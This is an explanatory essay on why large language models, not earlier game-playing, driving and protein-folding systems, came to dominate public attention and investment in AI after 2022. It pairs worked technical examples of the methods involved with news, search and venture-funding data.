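# Why large language models, and not earlier machine-learning systems, came to dominate attention to AI after 2022

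## Which AI systems are being compared, and which of them use deep learning?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that predict text and that people can direct in ordinary words to answer questions, translate, write or program. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made them familiar to the general public. Since then, LLMs have received most of the press coverage, public interest and investment that goes to artificial intelligence (AI). Other kinds of AI had produced striking results well before that. Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, a robot car won a desert race in 2005, and in 2020 a program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. These systems made headlines but did not come to define AI for the public. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*,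 a history column in Communications of the ACM, gives one academic's impression, though a common one, that colleagues who mention "artificial intelligence" now almost certainly mean the generative kind, and that protein folding no longer gets as much attention.

Like LLMs, AlphaGo (the Go program), AlphaFold (the protein program) and modern self-driving cars all rely on deep learning. The popular explanation that deep learning sets LLMs apart is therefore wrong for the best-known earlier systems. A more useful contrast is between a general-purpose model, which users can apply to many tasks by describing them in words or giving examples, and a single-purpose system, which its developers build and train for one task or one family of tasks.

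### Learning from examples

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, offer a toy case: a program that judges from a carrot's thickness and age whether it is edible. The program multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 (inedible) and 1 (edible):

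score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ × thickness + w₂ × age))

Training means finding good values for b, w₁ and w₂. Suppose all three start at zero, which gives every carrot a score of 0.5. The first training carrot is 2 cm thick, three weeks old and inedible, so its score is too high by 0.5. The training procedure lowers each weight in proportion to the error and to the measurement the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ drops to −0.10, w₂ to −0.15 and b to −0.05, and the same carrot now scores 0.33.

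The second carrot is also 2 cm thick, but it is one week old and edible. Its score of 0.40 is too low, so the correction raises the weights to about 0.02 for thickness and −0.09 for age. Because the two carrots are equally thick, thickness now barely affects the score, while greater age lowers it, even though nobody wrote a rule about age. The fresh carrot now scores 0.49 and the old one 0.44, and further rounds would widen the gap.

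Statisticians call this method logistic regression. It is also about the smallest possible neural network, with a single unit. A larger network arranges many units in layers, and each unit uses the previous layer's outputs as its measurements. Training follows the same principle, but an extra calculation called backpropagation traces the final error back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

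A model's architecture is the arrangement of its parts. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors across every part of an image, which works well because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere.

### Search and reinforcement learning

Several of the earlier systems also use search, which means choosing an action by exploring possible continuations and comparing their outcomes. A program for noughts and crosses can list every sequence of moves to the end of the game, then pick the move that gives it the best result against good play. Chess and Go have far too many continuations for that, so a program has to stop partway and estimate who is ahead.

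In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Games suit this training well because they keep score automatically. According to Communications of the ACM, this was true of the Atari games on which the London company DeepMind trained one of its systems.

Both techniques can be combined with deep learning. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won at chess in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero both use search. People designed Deep Blue's estimate of who is ahead by hand, whereas AlphaZero uses a neural network that learned the estimate from play.

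### What a language model predicts, and how a transformer relates words

Developers first train an LLM to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture that most LLMs use, defines the prediction task in The Batch's interview *AI Transformed* as "what's the next word in the sequence?" Given "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too", a model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary (in practice, often pieces of words). "Tired" might get a high probability, "wide" a lower one and "purple" almost none. The program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on prediction needs no human labels, because the word that actually comes next in the text is the right answer.

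Good predictions depend on knowing which words affect the meaning of others. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", "it" means the animal, but if the last word is changed to "wide", "it" means the street. A network uses the attention mechanism to weigh each part of its input against the others, and *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) describes the steps. Every word starts as a list of numbers. To update the list for "it", the network compares "it" with every other word in the sentence and computes a score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the words' lists using those weights.

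Suppose the only words scored were "animal" and "street", with scores of 2 and 0. The usual conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "animal" a weight of 0.88 and "street" 0.12. The new list for "it" would therefore contain mostly information about the animal. A layer of ordinary units processes the result, and the network repeats these steps several times. The scores are calculated using other weights, which training has adjusted much as it adjusted the weights for the carrots.

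Translation into French tests this, because the French words for "animal" and "street" differ in gender and the translation of "it" has to match the noun it refers to. Uszkoreit reports that the new network translated both versions correctly, which the Google Translate of the time did not, and that one of the network's steps gave the right noun more weight for "it" each time. That network processed the whole English sentence at once. In the GPT models that OpenAI later built, each word can use information only from the words before it, so "it" cannot use information from "tired", and the model has to make the connection when it processes "tired".

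Attention mechanisms were already part of the best translation systems. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, an architecture that kept attention but discarded the rest of the usual design, including the recurrent parts that work through a sentence one word after another. On a standard English-to-German test, the transformer beat the previous best result by more than 2 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. It also took much less time to train, which later helped make very large models practical.

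### Ten systems

The table lists the systems most often compared with LLMs, along with two language models. The year given for each system is that of the public result or release that made it known.

| System | Year | Task | Main method | Deep learning? | Single-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | Chess | Search, with a largely hand-designed estimate of each position | No | Yes |
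| Stanley | 2005 | Driving a desert course | Laser mapping, probabilistic reasoning and simple learned models of terrain | No | Yes |
| IBM Watson | 2011 | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Text search and many evidence scores, combined by logistic regression | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | Neural networks, reinforcement learning and search | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi and Go | Neural network, reinforcement learning from self-play, and search | Yes | Yes (one family of games, with separate training for each) |
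| Pluribus | 2019 | Six-player poker | Strategy learned from self-play, plus search | No | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Predicting protein structure | Neural network with attention mechanisms | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo's driver | 2020 | Driving passengers without a human driver | Neural networks, with detailed maps and planning software | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Any task a user can put as text | Transformer trained to predict text | Yes | No |
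| ChatGPT | 2022 | The same, in conversation | Transformer trained to predict text, then to follow instructions | Yes | No |

Four of the ten systems did not use deep learning. Deep Blue barely counts as machine learning, since people designed most of its chess knowledge. Stanley, a converted Volkswagen, did learn. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that the car's roof-mounted lasers could detect obstacles only to about 22 metres, too short a range for the speeds the team wanted. The software therefore took the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found safe and looked for similar colours further ahead in the camera image. It modelled those colours with a handful of bell-shaped statistical distributions, which it kept updating as the car moved.

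The team also used records of human driving to tune the laser software. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground that the software wrongly classified as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. Both components use machine learning, but neither uses a neural network.

Watson is perhaps the most instructive case, because its task looks much like a chatbot's. In January 2011 it defeated two human champions at answering questions in ordinary language, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. For each question, Watson ranked hundreds of candidate answers with the same formula as the carrot example, but it used 550 measurements per candidate instead of two per carrot. It was trained on 5.7 million pairs of questions and candidate answers.

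Gondek and colleagues had tried single-layer and multilayer neural networks for ranking answers from ready-made evidence scores, and consistently got better results from logistic regression. Because they tested the networks of that period on this narrow task, their results provide little evidence about what a much larger network could do with raw text.

Superhuman play did not require deep learning, since Deep Blue, Watson and Pluribus all beat leading human players without it (Stanley's opponents were other robots). Pluribus did so as late as 2019, when most AI researchers had long since moved to neural networks. But AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold 2 and Waymo's driver, the best-known systems of the decade before ChatGPT, all depend on deep networks. AlphaFold 2 also shares the attention mechanism with LLMs.

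The last column involves some judgement. It depends on who can give the system a new kind of task and how much work that takes, not on breadth of subject matter alone. AlphaZero mastered three games with one learning method, and Watson took questions on almost any subject, but moving either to a new kind of task meant more work for its developers. A GPT-3 user could set a new task by typing a description and a few examples.

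### Researchers had already switched

Researchers moved to deep learning about a decade before the public became interested in LLMs. Most histories of this shift single out an image-recognition contest. From 2010 to 2017, the organisers of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images, ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 categories. A program could name up to five categories for each image, and the organisers counted an error if none was correct.

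The winners in 2010 and 2011 combined hand-designed image features with statistical classifiers. The 2010 winner got 28.2% of the images wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the 2011 winner got 25.8% wrong, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 the only deep-learning entry, a convolutional network known as AlexNet, cut the error to 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up.

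Other teams quickly adopted convolutional networks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the competition, calls 2012 a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013, and almost all in 2014, used them. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person.

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have said that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012. They are not neutral, but publication counts are consistent with their account. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, estimate that research on deep learning surged from 2013 while research on rival methods stayed flat.

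They are also wary of crediting one contest alone. Similar trends were under way with other image collections and in language processing, and AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a network LeCun built in 1989. The main differences were that AlexNet ran on graphics processors and was far larger, with 60 million adjustable weights compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network.

The arrival of deep learning therefore cannot explain why public attention shifted when it did. Researchers had adopted deep learning by about 2014, and AlphaGo showed it to a worldwide audience in 2016. Transformer language models were not new in November 2022 either, since OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers two years earlier. The question is why general-purpose language models drew more public attention after 2022 than single-purpose deep-learning systems ever had, even though some of those systems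 were better than any human at their task.

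## How far did attention and money move after 2022, and where had they been before?

English-language news coverage of AI grew about sixfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. But investors put less money into AI companies in 2023 than in either 2021 or 2022, and the annual total did not climb far above its earlier peak until 2025. Earlier AI systems had also attracted attention and money. A Go match played by an AI system drew an enormous audience in East Asia, and self-driving cars were the largest category of AI investment in 2019.

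### A huge audience for Go, mostly in East Asia

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go professional with 18 world titles. Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), writes that the games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, about a fifth of the country's population, while most Americans barely noticed them. Google, which had bought AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, two years earlier, gave a lower figure at the time, reporting that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams and that a hashtag for the match drew 200 million page views on the social network Weibo.

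Both figures may be right, because Google's covers only live streams, whereas Kai-Fu Lee's may include television or count someone who watched all five games as five viewers. Both sources also had some reason to prefer big numbers. Google owned AlphaGo, and Lee, who runs a venture fund in Beijing, argues that the match was China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that prompted the American space programme. Even tens of millions is a large audience for a research demonstration.

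As evidence of the effect, Kai-Fu Lee points to what happened after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in May 2017. Less than two months later the Chinese government published a national plan for AI, and that year China accounted for 48% of the world's venture funding for AI (money invested in young private companies in return for a stake). Officials had presumably started work on the plan before Ke Jie lost, so the timing alone does not show that the matches caused it.

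Search data support a narrower claim. In *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?*, Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling found that Google searches about AI spiked during the 2016 match in countries where "AlphaGo" was a common search term, but not in other countries. Four of the five places with the most interest in AI during the year they studied were in East Asia. They left out China, where few people use Google, so their data cannot test Kai-Fu Lee's claim directly. Google also publishes the relative popularity of searches instead of their number, so the spike does not show how many people became curious about AI.

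### News coverage grew sixfold, not tenfold

Journalists had begun writing more about AI well before ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews the earlier research, which mostly dates the rise to 2014–2016. In one study it cites, about 40% of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year. Another found that coverage in leading British and American outlets declined after 2018.

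One study searched 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites for articles published between the end of May 2022 and the end of May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's launch. Removing duplicates and pages that did not mention AI in the text left 5,846 articles. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, 6.4 times as many.

The paper's abstract nevertheless gives the increase as "tenfold", which the paper never explains. The monthly counts for the whole sample support only a sixfold rise. The higher figure may come from the variation between sites. Coverage grew roughly tenfold on the five India-based sites, but it only about tripled on BuzzFeed and grew a little more than sixfold on Forbes, which had written the most about AI before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from the six months before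 the launch.

Even that figure may be slightly high, because Ryazanov and colleagues collected the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. They also left out subscription sites such as the New York Times, the main source for much of the earlier research, so their counts are not a continuation of the older series.

On 15 of the 18 sites, 50% to 75% of the AI articles published after the launch mention ChatGPT. If that range held for the whole sample, roughly 210 to 420 articles a month mentioned AI but not ChatGPT, compared with 132 AI articles a month before the launch. Other AI topics, or at least other products, therefore seem to have gained coverage too, though some of these articles must have been about rival chatbots. The study did not count articles about protein folding or self-driving cars separately.

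Coverage grew without becoming more favourable. Ryazanov and colleagues took 200 sentences containing language about danger from each period and had two people classify them. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one person's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's.

Online news coverage of ChatGPT jumped on 4 December 2022, levelled off for a month and then grew steadily from 4 January, according to GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, which uses a worldwide news database. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* places the main rise in January and February 2023, about two months after the launch. Around then, the media company BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft built a related chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a competitor called Bard.

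These announcements can't explain the whole rise, because coverage had already been growing for weeks when BuzzFeed made its announcement in late January and Microsoft and Google made theirs in early February. They may well have kept it growing, but coverage did not peak then. Six months after the launch, Columbia Journalism Review thought it was unlikely to cool soon. By then ChatGPT had overtaken virtual reality and deepfakes in coverage, and was getting about as much as Bitcoin had in 2021, when Bitcoin's price peaked.

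### Searches, surveys and use

Search interest in ChatGPT followed almost the same path as news coverage, according to the GDELT Project. The two are hard to separate, because news coverage prompts searches and editors assign stories on topics people are searching for.

The size of the rise in searches is less certain. Google Trends reports popularity on a scale from 0 to 100, so it can hardly show a rise of more than a hundredfold, yet Ryazanov and colleagues rely on it to describe interest in AI as reaching levels "several orders of magnitude higher" than in the preceding year. The word "ChatGPT" also had no search history before November 2022, so any growth rate for it is close to meaningless.

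Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, report an apparently contrary result. They combined monthly US searches for 20 AI-related terms from 2014 to 2023 into one index and modelled it together with counts of new AI patents. They tested for a break around several 2022 milestones, including the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, compared the results with placebo dates, and found no robust break tied to any milestone.

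This is weak evidence against a surge in public interest. The test examined how patents and searches behaved together, which could stay the same even if searches rose sharply. The index also measures general interest in AI over ten years. The later surge in searches for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) appeared in a separate component of the search data, which the main analysis did not use.

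Both search series stop in 2023, but surveys cover later years. In an April 2023 Fox News poll, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, about half of voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of AI statistics, cites an estimate that the share of US adults using generative AI rose from 48% to 56% between 2025 and early 2026. The same report gives US adoption as 28.3% in a ranking of countries, so the figure depends on how researchers define and measure use.

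Company surveys show more use of the older kinds of AI than news coverage would suggest. Customers and journalists had little reason to notice a program that detected fraud in a bank's back office. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) found that 58% of large companies surveyed reported having adopted AI in at least one function or business unit, three years before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI gives 55% for organisations worldwide in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025, though the samples differ.

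### Investment fell before it surged

Stanford HAI publishes two investment totals. Private investment covers venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Corporate investment adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Private investment in AI ($ billion) | All corporate investment in AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 58.2 | 103.3 |
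| 2020 | 73.8 | 221.9 |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

Private investment in AI fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, and corporate investment by 44%. Total investment was still falling in 2023, even though ChatGPT was available all year and newspapers covered it heavily. This was partly because 2021 had been an exceptional year for startups of every kind. Funding for all startups reached $375 billion in the second half of 2021, a half-year record that stood until 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*).

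Private investment in AI narrowly passed its 2021 level in 2024, and corporate investment passed its own 2021 level only in 2025. For AI as a whole, the investment boom therefore began about two years after November 2022.

Generative AI companies received $170.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in 2025, or almost half. Stanford HAI reports that this was an increase of more than 200% from 2024, which means they received less than $57 billion that year. Generative AI therefore accounted for at least 59% of the growth in private investment between the two years.

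The remaining AI companies also raised more money, up from at least $94 billion to about $174 billion, so language models did not simply take money away from them. Some of these companies, however, supply the data centres and software on which language models run. "Generative AI" includes programs that make images, music and video as well as language models.

Other analysts define generative AI investment more narrowly. Struta (2025), of the data company S&P Global, counts $73.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, including investment in developers of large models such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanford HAI's full-year figure is $97 billion higher, and the missing quarter is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Stanford HAI's count more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, and Struta's was on track to do the same, so the rise in investment is much better established than the total.

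### The shrinking share for self-driving cars

Perrault and colleagues put investment in autonomous vehicles at $7.7 billion over the year before their report, 9.9% of all AI investment. Drug and cancer research and facial recognition came next, with $4.7 billion each. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $7.9 billion into autonomous vehicles in 2025, but that was 2.3% of the total and ranked ninth of 25 categories. The largest category, which combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, received $143.2 billion, or 42%.

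Investment in self-driving cars hardly changed in dollars and fell after inflation, while its share dropped by about three-quarters. Keeping a 9.9% share would have required about $34 billion in 2025.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 total covers only private financing, while the 2019 total appears to include acquisitions, public offerings and minority stakes as well as startup investment. If $7.7 billion was 9.9% of the 2019 total, that total was about $78 billion, which matches the sum of the four categories that Perrault and colleagues give for that year. Startup investment made up only about $37 billion of it. If all the vehicle money had gone to startups, vehicles' share of startup investment would have been about 21%, and the fall since then even steeper.

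The underlying data have changed too. The 2019 report gives about $37 billion of startup investment up to early November of that year, while the 2026 report gives $58.2 billion of private investment for 2019. Facial recognition, third on the 2019 list, is no longer a category. These differences make the size of the fall uncertain, but $7.7 billion is between 7% and 21% of the 2019 total, depending on which available figure is used, and even 7% is well above 2.3%.

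Figures for a single year also depend heavily on whether a large company happened to raise money. In February 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, sold $16 billion of shares at a valuation of $126 billion (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). That round was twice the 2025 total for the whole vehicle category. Waymo also borrowed $5 billion in October.

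### Two companies took a third of the world's venture funding

Even Waymo's round was small by 2026 standards. Startups of all kinds raised $510 billion in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to data from Crunchbase that Riley reports. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of that, or 43%. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter, nearly a third of that quarter's venture funding worldwide.

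The pace slowed in the third quarter. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) cites Crunchbase's total of $159 billion in venture funding, of which AI companies received $102 billion, or 64%. That share was smaller than in either of the previous two quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier. No company raised more than $5 billion in a single round, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot have added much to their totals. Over the first nine months, those two companies received about a third of all venture funding, while Waymo received $16 billion, or 2.4%.

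The concentration is even greater in the United States. AI's share of US venture deal value rose from 50.9% in 2024 to 65.4% in 2025, according to NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts the share at 82.7% for the first three quarters of 2026. US startups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the previous quarterly record (GamesBeat, *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*, 2026). Five companies raised $195.6 billion of that, or nearly three-quarters, according to PitchBook (2026), the data company that produced the quarterly figure.

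Data companies disagree about the totals, though not by enough to change this picture. For the first three quarters of 2026, Dominguez has $698 billion worldwide, compared with $669 billion from Crunchbase's figures. For the third quarter alone, the accounting firm KPMG has $170.9 billion where Crunchbase has $159 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). (KPMG's number happens to match Stanford HAI's figure for generative AI in 2025, but it measures something else.)

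A more serious problem is deciding what counts as an AI company. Databricks, whose main business is software for storing and analysing companies' data, raised one of the two largest AI rounds of the third quarter. Founders have a reason to call their companies AI companies when investors are looking for them, so some of the rise in AI's share probably comes from relabelling familiar kinds of business. Not all the money went to developers of language models, either. Of the 16 companies that raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter, Riley counts seven as frontier labs, meaning developers of the most advanced AI models.

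Venture figures also exclude what large companies spend on their own projects. This affects comparisons with earlier systems, because several of the best known were developed inside one company. Google paid for AlphaGo and AlphaFold through DeepMind, so the cost did not appear in any funding round. Alphabet still pays much of the cost of Waymo. The division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). At that rate it would lose more than $8 billion in a year, about as much as private investors put into all autonomous vehicle companies in 2025, although the division also contains other businesses.

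The same gap also hides spending on language models, and probably more of it. The biggest cloud companies have more than doubled their yearly capital expenditure since ChatGPT's release, according to Stanford HAI, partly to build data centres for AI. The private investment figures also leave out government money. The same report cites an estimate that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment the report records for China from 2013 to 2025, so the private figures are a particularly poor guide to which kinds of AI China has paid for.

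## How did programs come to beat the best human players, and why did no mass product follow?

Programs beat the best players at chess, poker and Go by working through huge numbers of ways a game could continue, either during play or in training beforehand. This worked because a computer can apply the rules of a game exactly and can always determine who won. Little of the work that people pay for has both exact rules and a result that a computer can check. Each program also did only one thing, and chess and Go players could soon get strong programs for free.

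### Deep Blue: search with hand-written chess knowledge

Deep Blue searched through moves and replies as deeply as time allowed, then gave each resulting position a score. The score was a weighted sum, much like the one in the carrot example, except that people chose what to measure and set most of the weights. For example, if being a pawn ahead adds 1 and having an exposed king subtracts 0.4, a position with both features scores 0.6.

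The program assumes that its opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. If move A allows two replies, which lead to scores of 1 and 0, then A is worth 0. If the program then finds a reply to move B that wins a rook for the opponent, for a score of −5, it can skip the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A and they can't raise its score. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first.

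Much of the skill in chess programming went into refinements. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes those in Stockfish, a later champion program with a design similar to Deep Blue's. For example, a position's score is reliable only if the position is quiet. If the search stopped just after a queen had taken a defended pawn, the program would appear to have won a pawn when it was about to lose its queen. Stockfish therefore plays out any pending captures before it scores a position.

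Deep Blue's designers built their chess knowledge into custom chips. They aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of chess computers, according to their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. The machine linked 30 computers, each with 16 chess chips, and examined 200 million positions a second on average. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Deep Blue did not learn from one game to the next, but its programmers changed its evaluation weights between games (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*).

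### Pluribus: learning from regret

This kind of search doesn't work well in poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, points out that a good chess move is good no matter how often a player makes it. But if a poker player bets only with strong hands, everyone will soon fold in response. A strong poker strategy therefore has to specify how often to take each action and include some bluffs.

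Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock. A program that looked one move ahead could therefore settle on rock, and the opponent could then switch to paper and win every round.

Pluribus worked out its probabilities with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against copies of itself, at first completely at random. After each simulated hand it goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what every alternative would have earned on average. The regret for an action is the difference between what that action would have earned and what the current strategy earned:

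regret(action) = value(action) − value(current strategy)

The program adds up each action's regret over all the simulated hands. The standard update rule, regret matching, then sets each action's probability in proportion to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero.

Suppose a player folds, calls or raises with equal probability at some decision. Folding would have lost 100 chips, calling would have won 50 and raising 110, so the current strategy earned 20 on average.

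| Action | Value | Regret | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −100 | −120 | 33% | 0% |
| Call | 50 | 30 | 33% | 30/120 = 25% |
| Raise | 110 | 90 | 33% | 90/120 = 75% |

The other copies are changing their strategies at the same time. If they start answering raises only with good hands, raising will earn less, the total regret for raising will fall, and the player will call more often again.

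In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. No such guarantee exists for six-player poker, but Brown and Sandholm used the method anyway and judged it by its results.

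The full game has far too many situations to treat one by one. Pluribus therefore considered only one to 14 bet sizes at each decision, and in training it treated similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as the same. It computed this rough strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the server would have cost about $144. After the first round of betting in each hand, Pluribus searched ahead for a better strategy. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors mistake, the search assumed that every player could switch between four styles for the rest of the hand, such as folding more or raising more. Pluribus ran on two processors during play, while AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol.

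Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns playing the poker program Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about 480 big blinds in total. (The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes at the start of each hand.) Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate, but the standard error was 25 thousandths, so the 95% range runs from about zero to 97 thousandths. The result is fairly good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but weak evidence of how much stronger it was.

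In a second experiment, two more professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won again, by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Its lead over one of the two, Chris Ferguson, was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero: a network that guides the search

Another reason Deep Blue's approach didn't work for Go is that nobody managed to write good rules of thumb for judging positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games. Programs had to learn to judge them from examples. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games.

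AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, called the prior, which indicates how promising the move looks before any search. The other is the value, an estimate of the final result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

The search consists of many short simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move that led there. At each step along the way, the program follows the move with the highest total of

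Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the move's prior, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of visits to the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Take a position with 100 visits and let c be 1. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 79 visits and an average value of 0.30. Move B has a prior of 0.4, 19 visits and an average value of 0.20. (Other moves account for the last two visits.)

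- Move A: 0.30 + 0.5 × 10 / 80 = 0.36
- Move B: 0.20 + 0.4 × 10 / 20 = 0.40

The next simulation tries B, even though A has done better so far, because the search has explored B much less. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so if B keeps averaging 0.20, the search returns to A after five more visits. When the thinking time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

Search can also lead a program to choose a move to which it first gave a low probability. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that Google estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Google gave the same estimate for Lee's best move of the match, which won him the fourth game.

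Self-play supplies the training data. The network begins with random weights, so its first games are close to random. Training then moves the network's value for each position towards the game's final result, and its priors towards the share of visits that each move received in the search. In the example, A received 79% of the visits but had a prior of only 50%, so training would raise its prior. Because the search looks ahead, the visit shares are usually a better guide to good moves than the priors. Training on them improves the network, which in turn improves the next round of searches.

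Silver and colleagues applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a separate network for each game. They ran a 100-game match in each against a leading program. The opponent in Go was AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned entirely from self-play.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | Training time | Training games |
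|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after three days' training) | 60, 0, 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training. This figure is a little misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips just to generate the games. One chip would have needed about 19 years to generate the games for Go. The chess match may also somewhat overstate AlphaZero's strength, since Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had analysed. But AlphaZero won while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which moves to examine.

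*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first game program to be both general and strong. Only its learning method was general, though, because each network could play just one game.

### Which other tasks suit these methods?

AlphaZero needed fixed rules, a program that could apply them perfectly to any sequence of moves, and a clear score at the end. Pluribus needed the same things, because calculating regret requires knowing what would have happened after a different choice. These conditions let a program practise millions of times at little cost and without a human judge.

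| Task | Fixed rules? | Exact simulator? | Clear score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go, poker | Yes | Yes | Yes, the result or the chips won |
| Finding a faster algorithm | Yes | Yes, a computer can run each candidate | Yes, the number of steps |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Yes | Yes, a proof checker | Yes, the proof passes or fails |
| Driving in a city | Partly | No, other road users are hard to predict | Partly, since safety, speed and comfort conflict |
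| Drafting a contract | Partly | No | No |

Contract drafting lacks the conditions that let programs master games. The law sets some rules, but a lawyer may write almost anything within them. No simulator can predict exactly how the other side will negotiate or how a judge would read a clause in ten years. Most contracts never reach a court, so the faults in a badly written one may never be discovered. Two clients may want different things from the same agreement. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million finished games with known results, and nobody could produce anything comparable for contracts.

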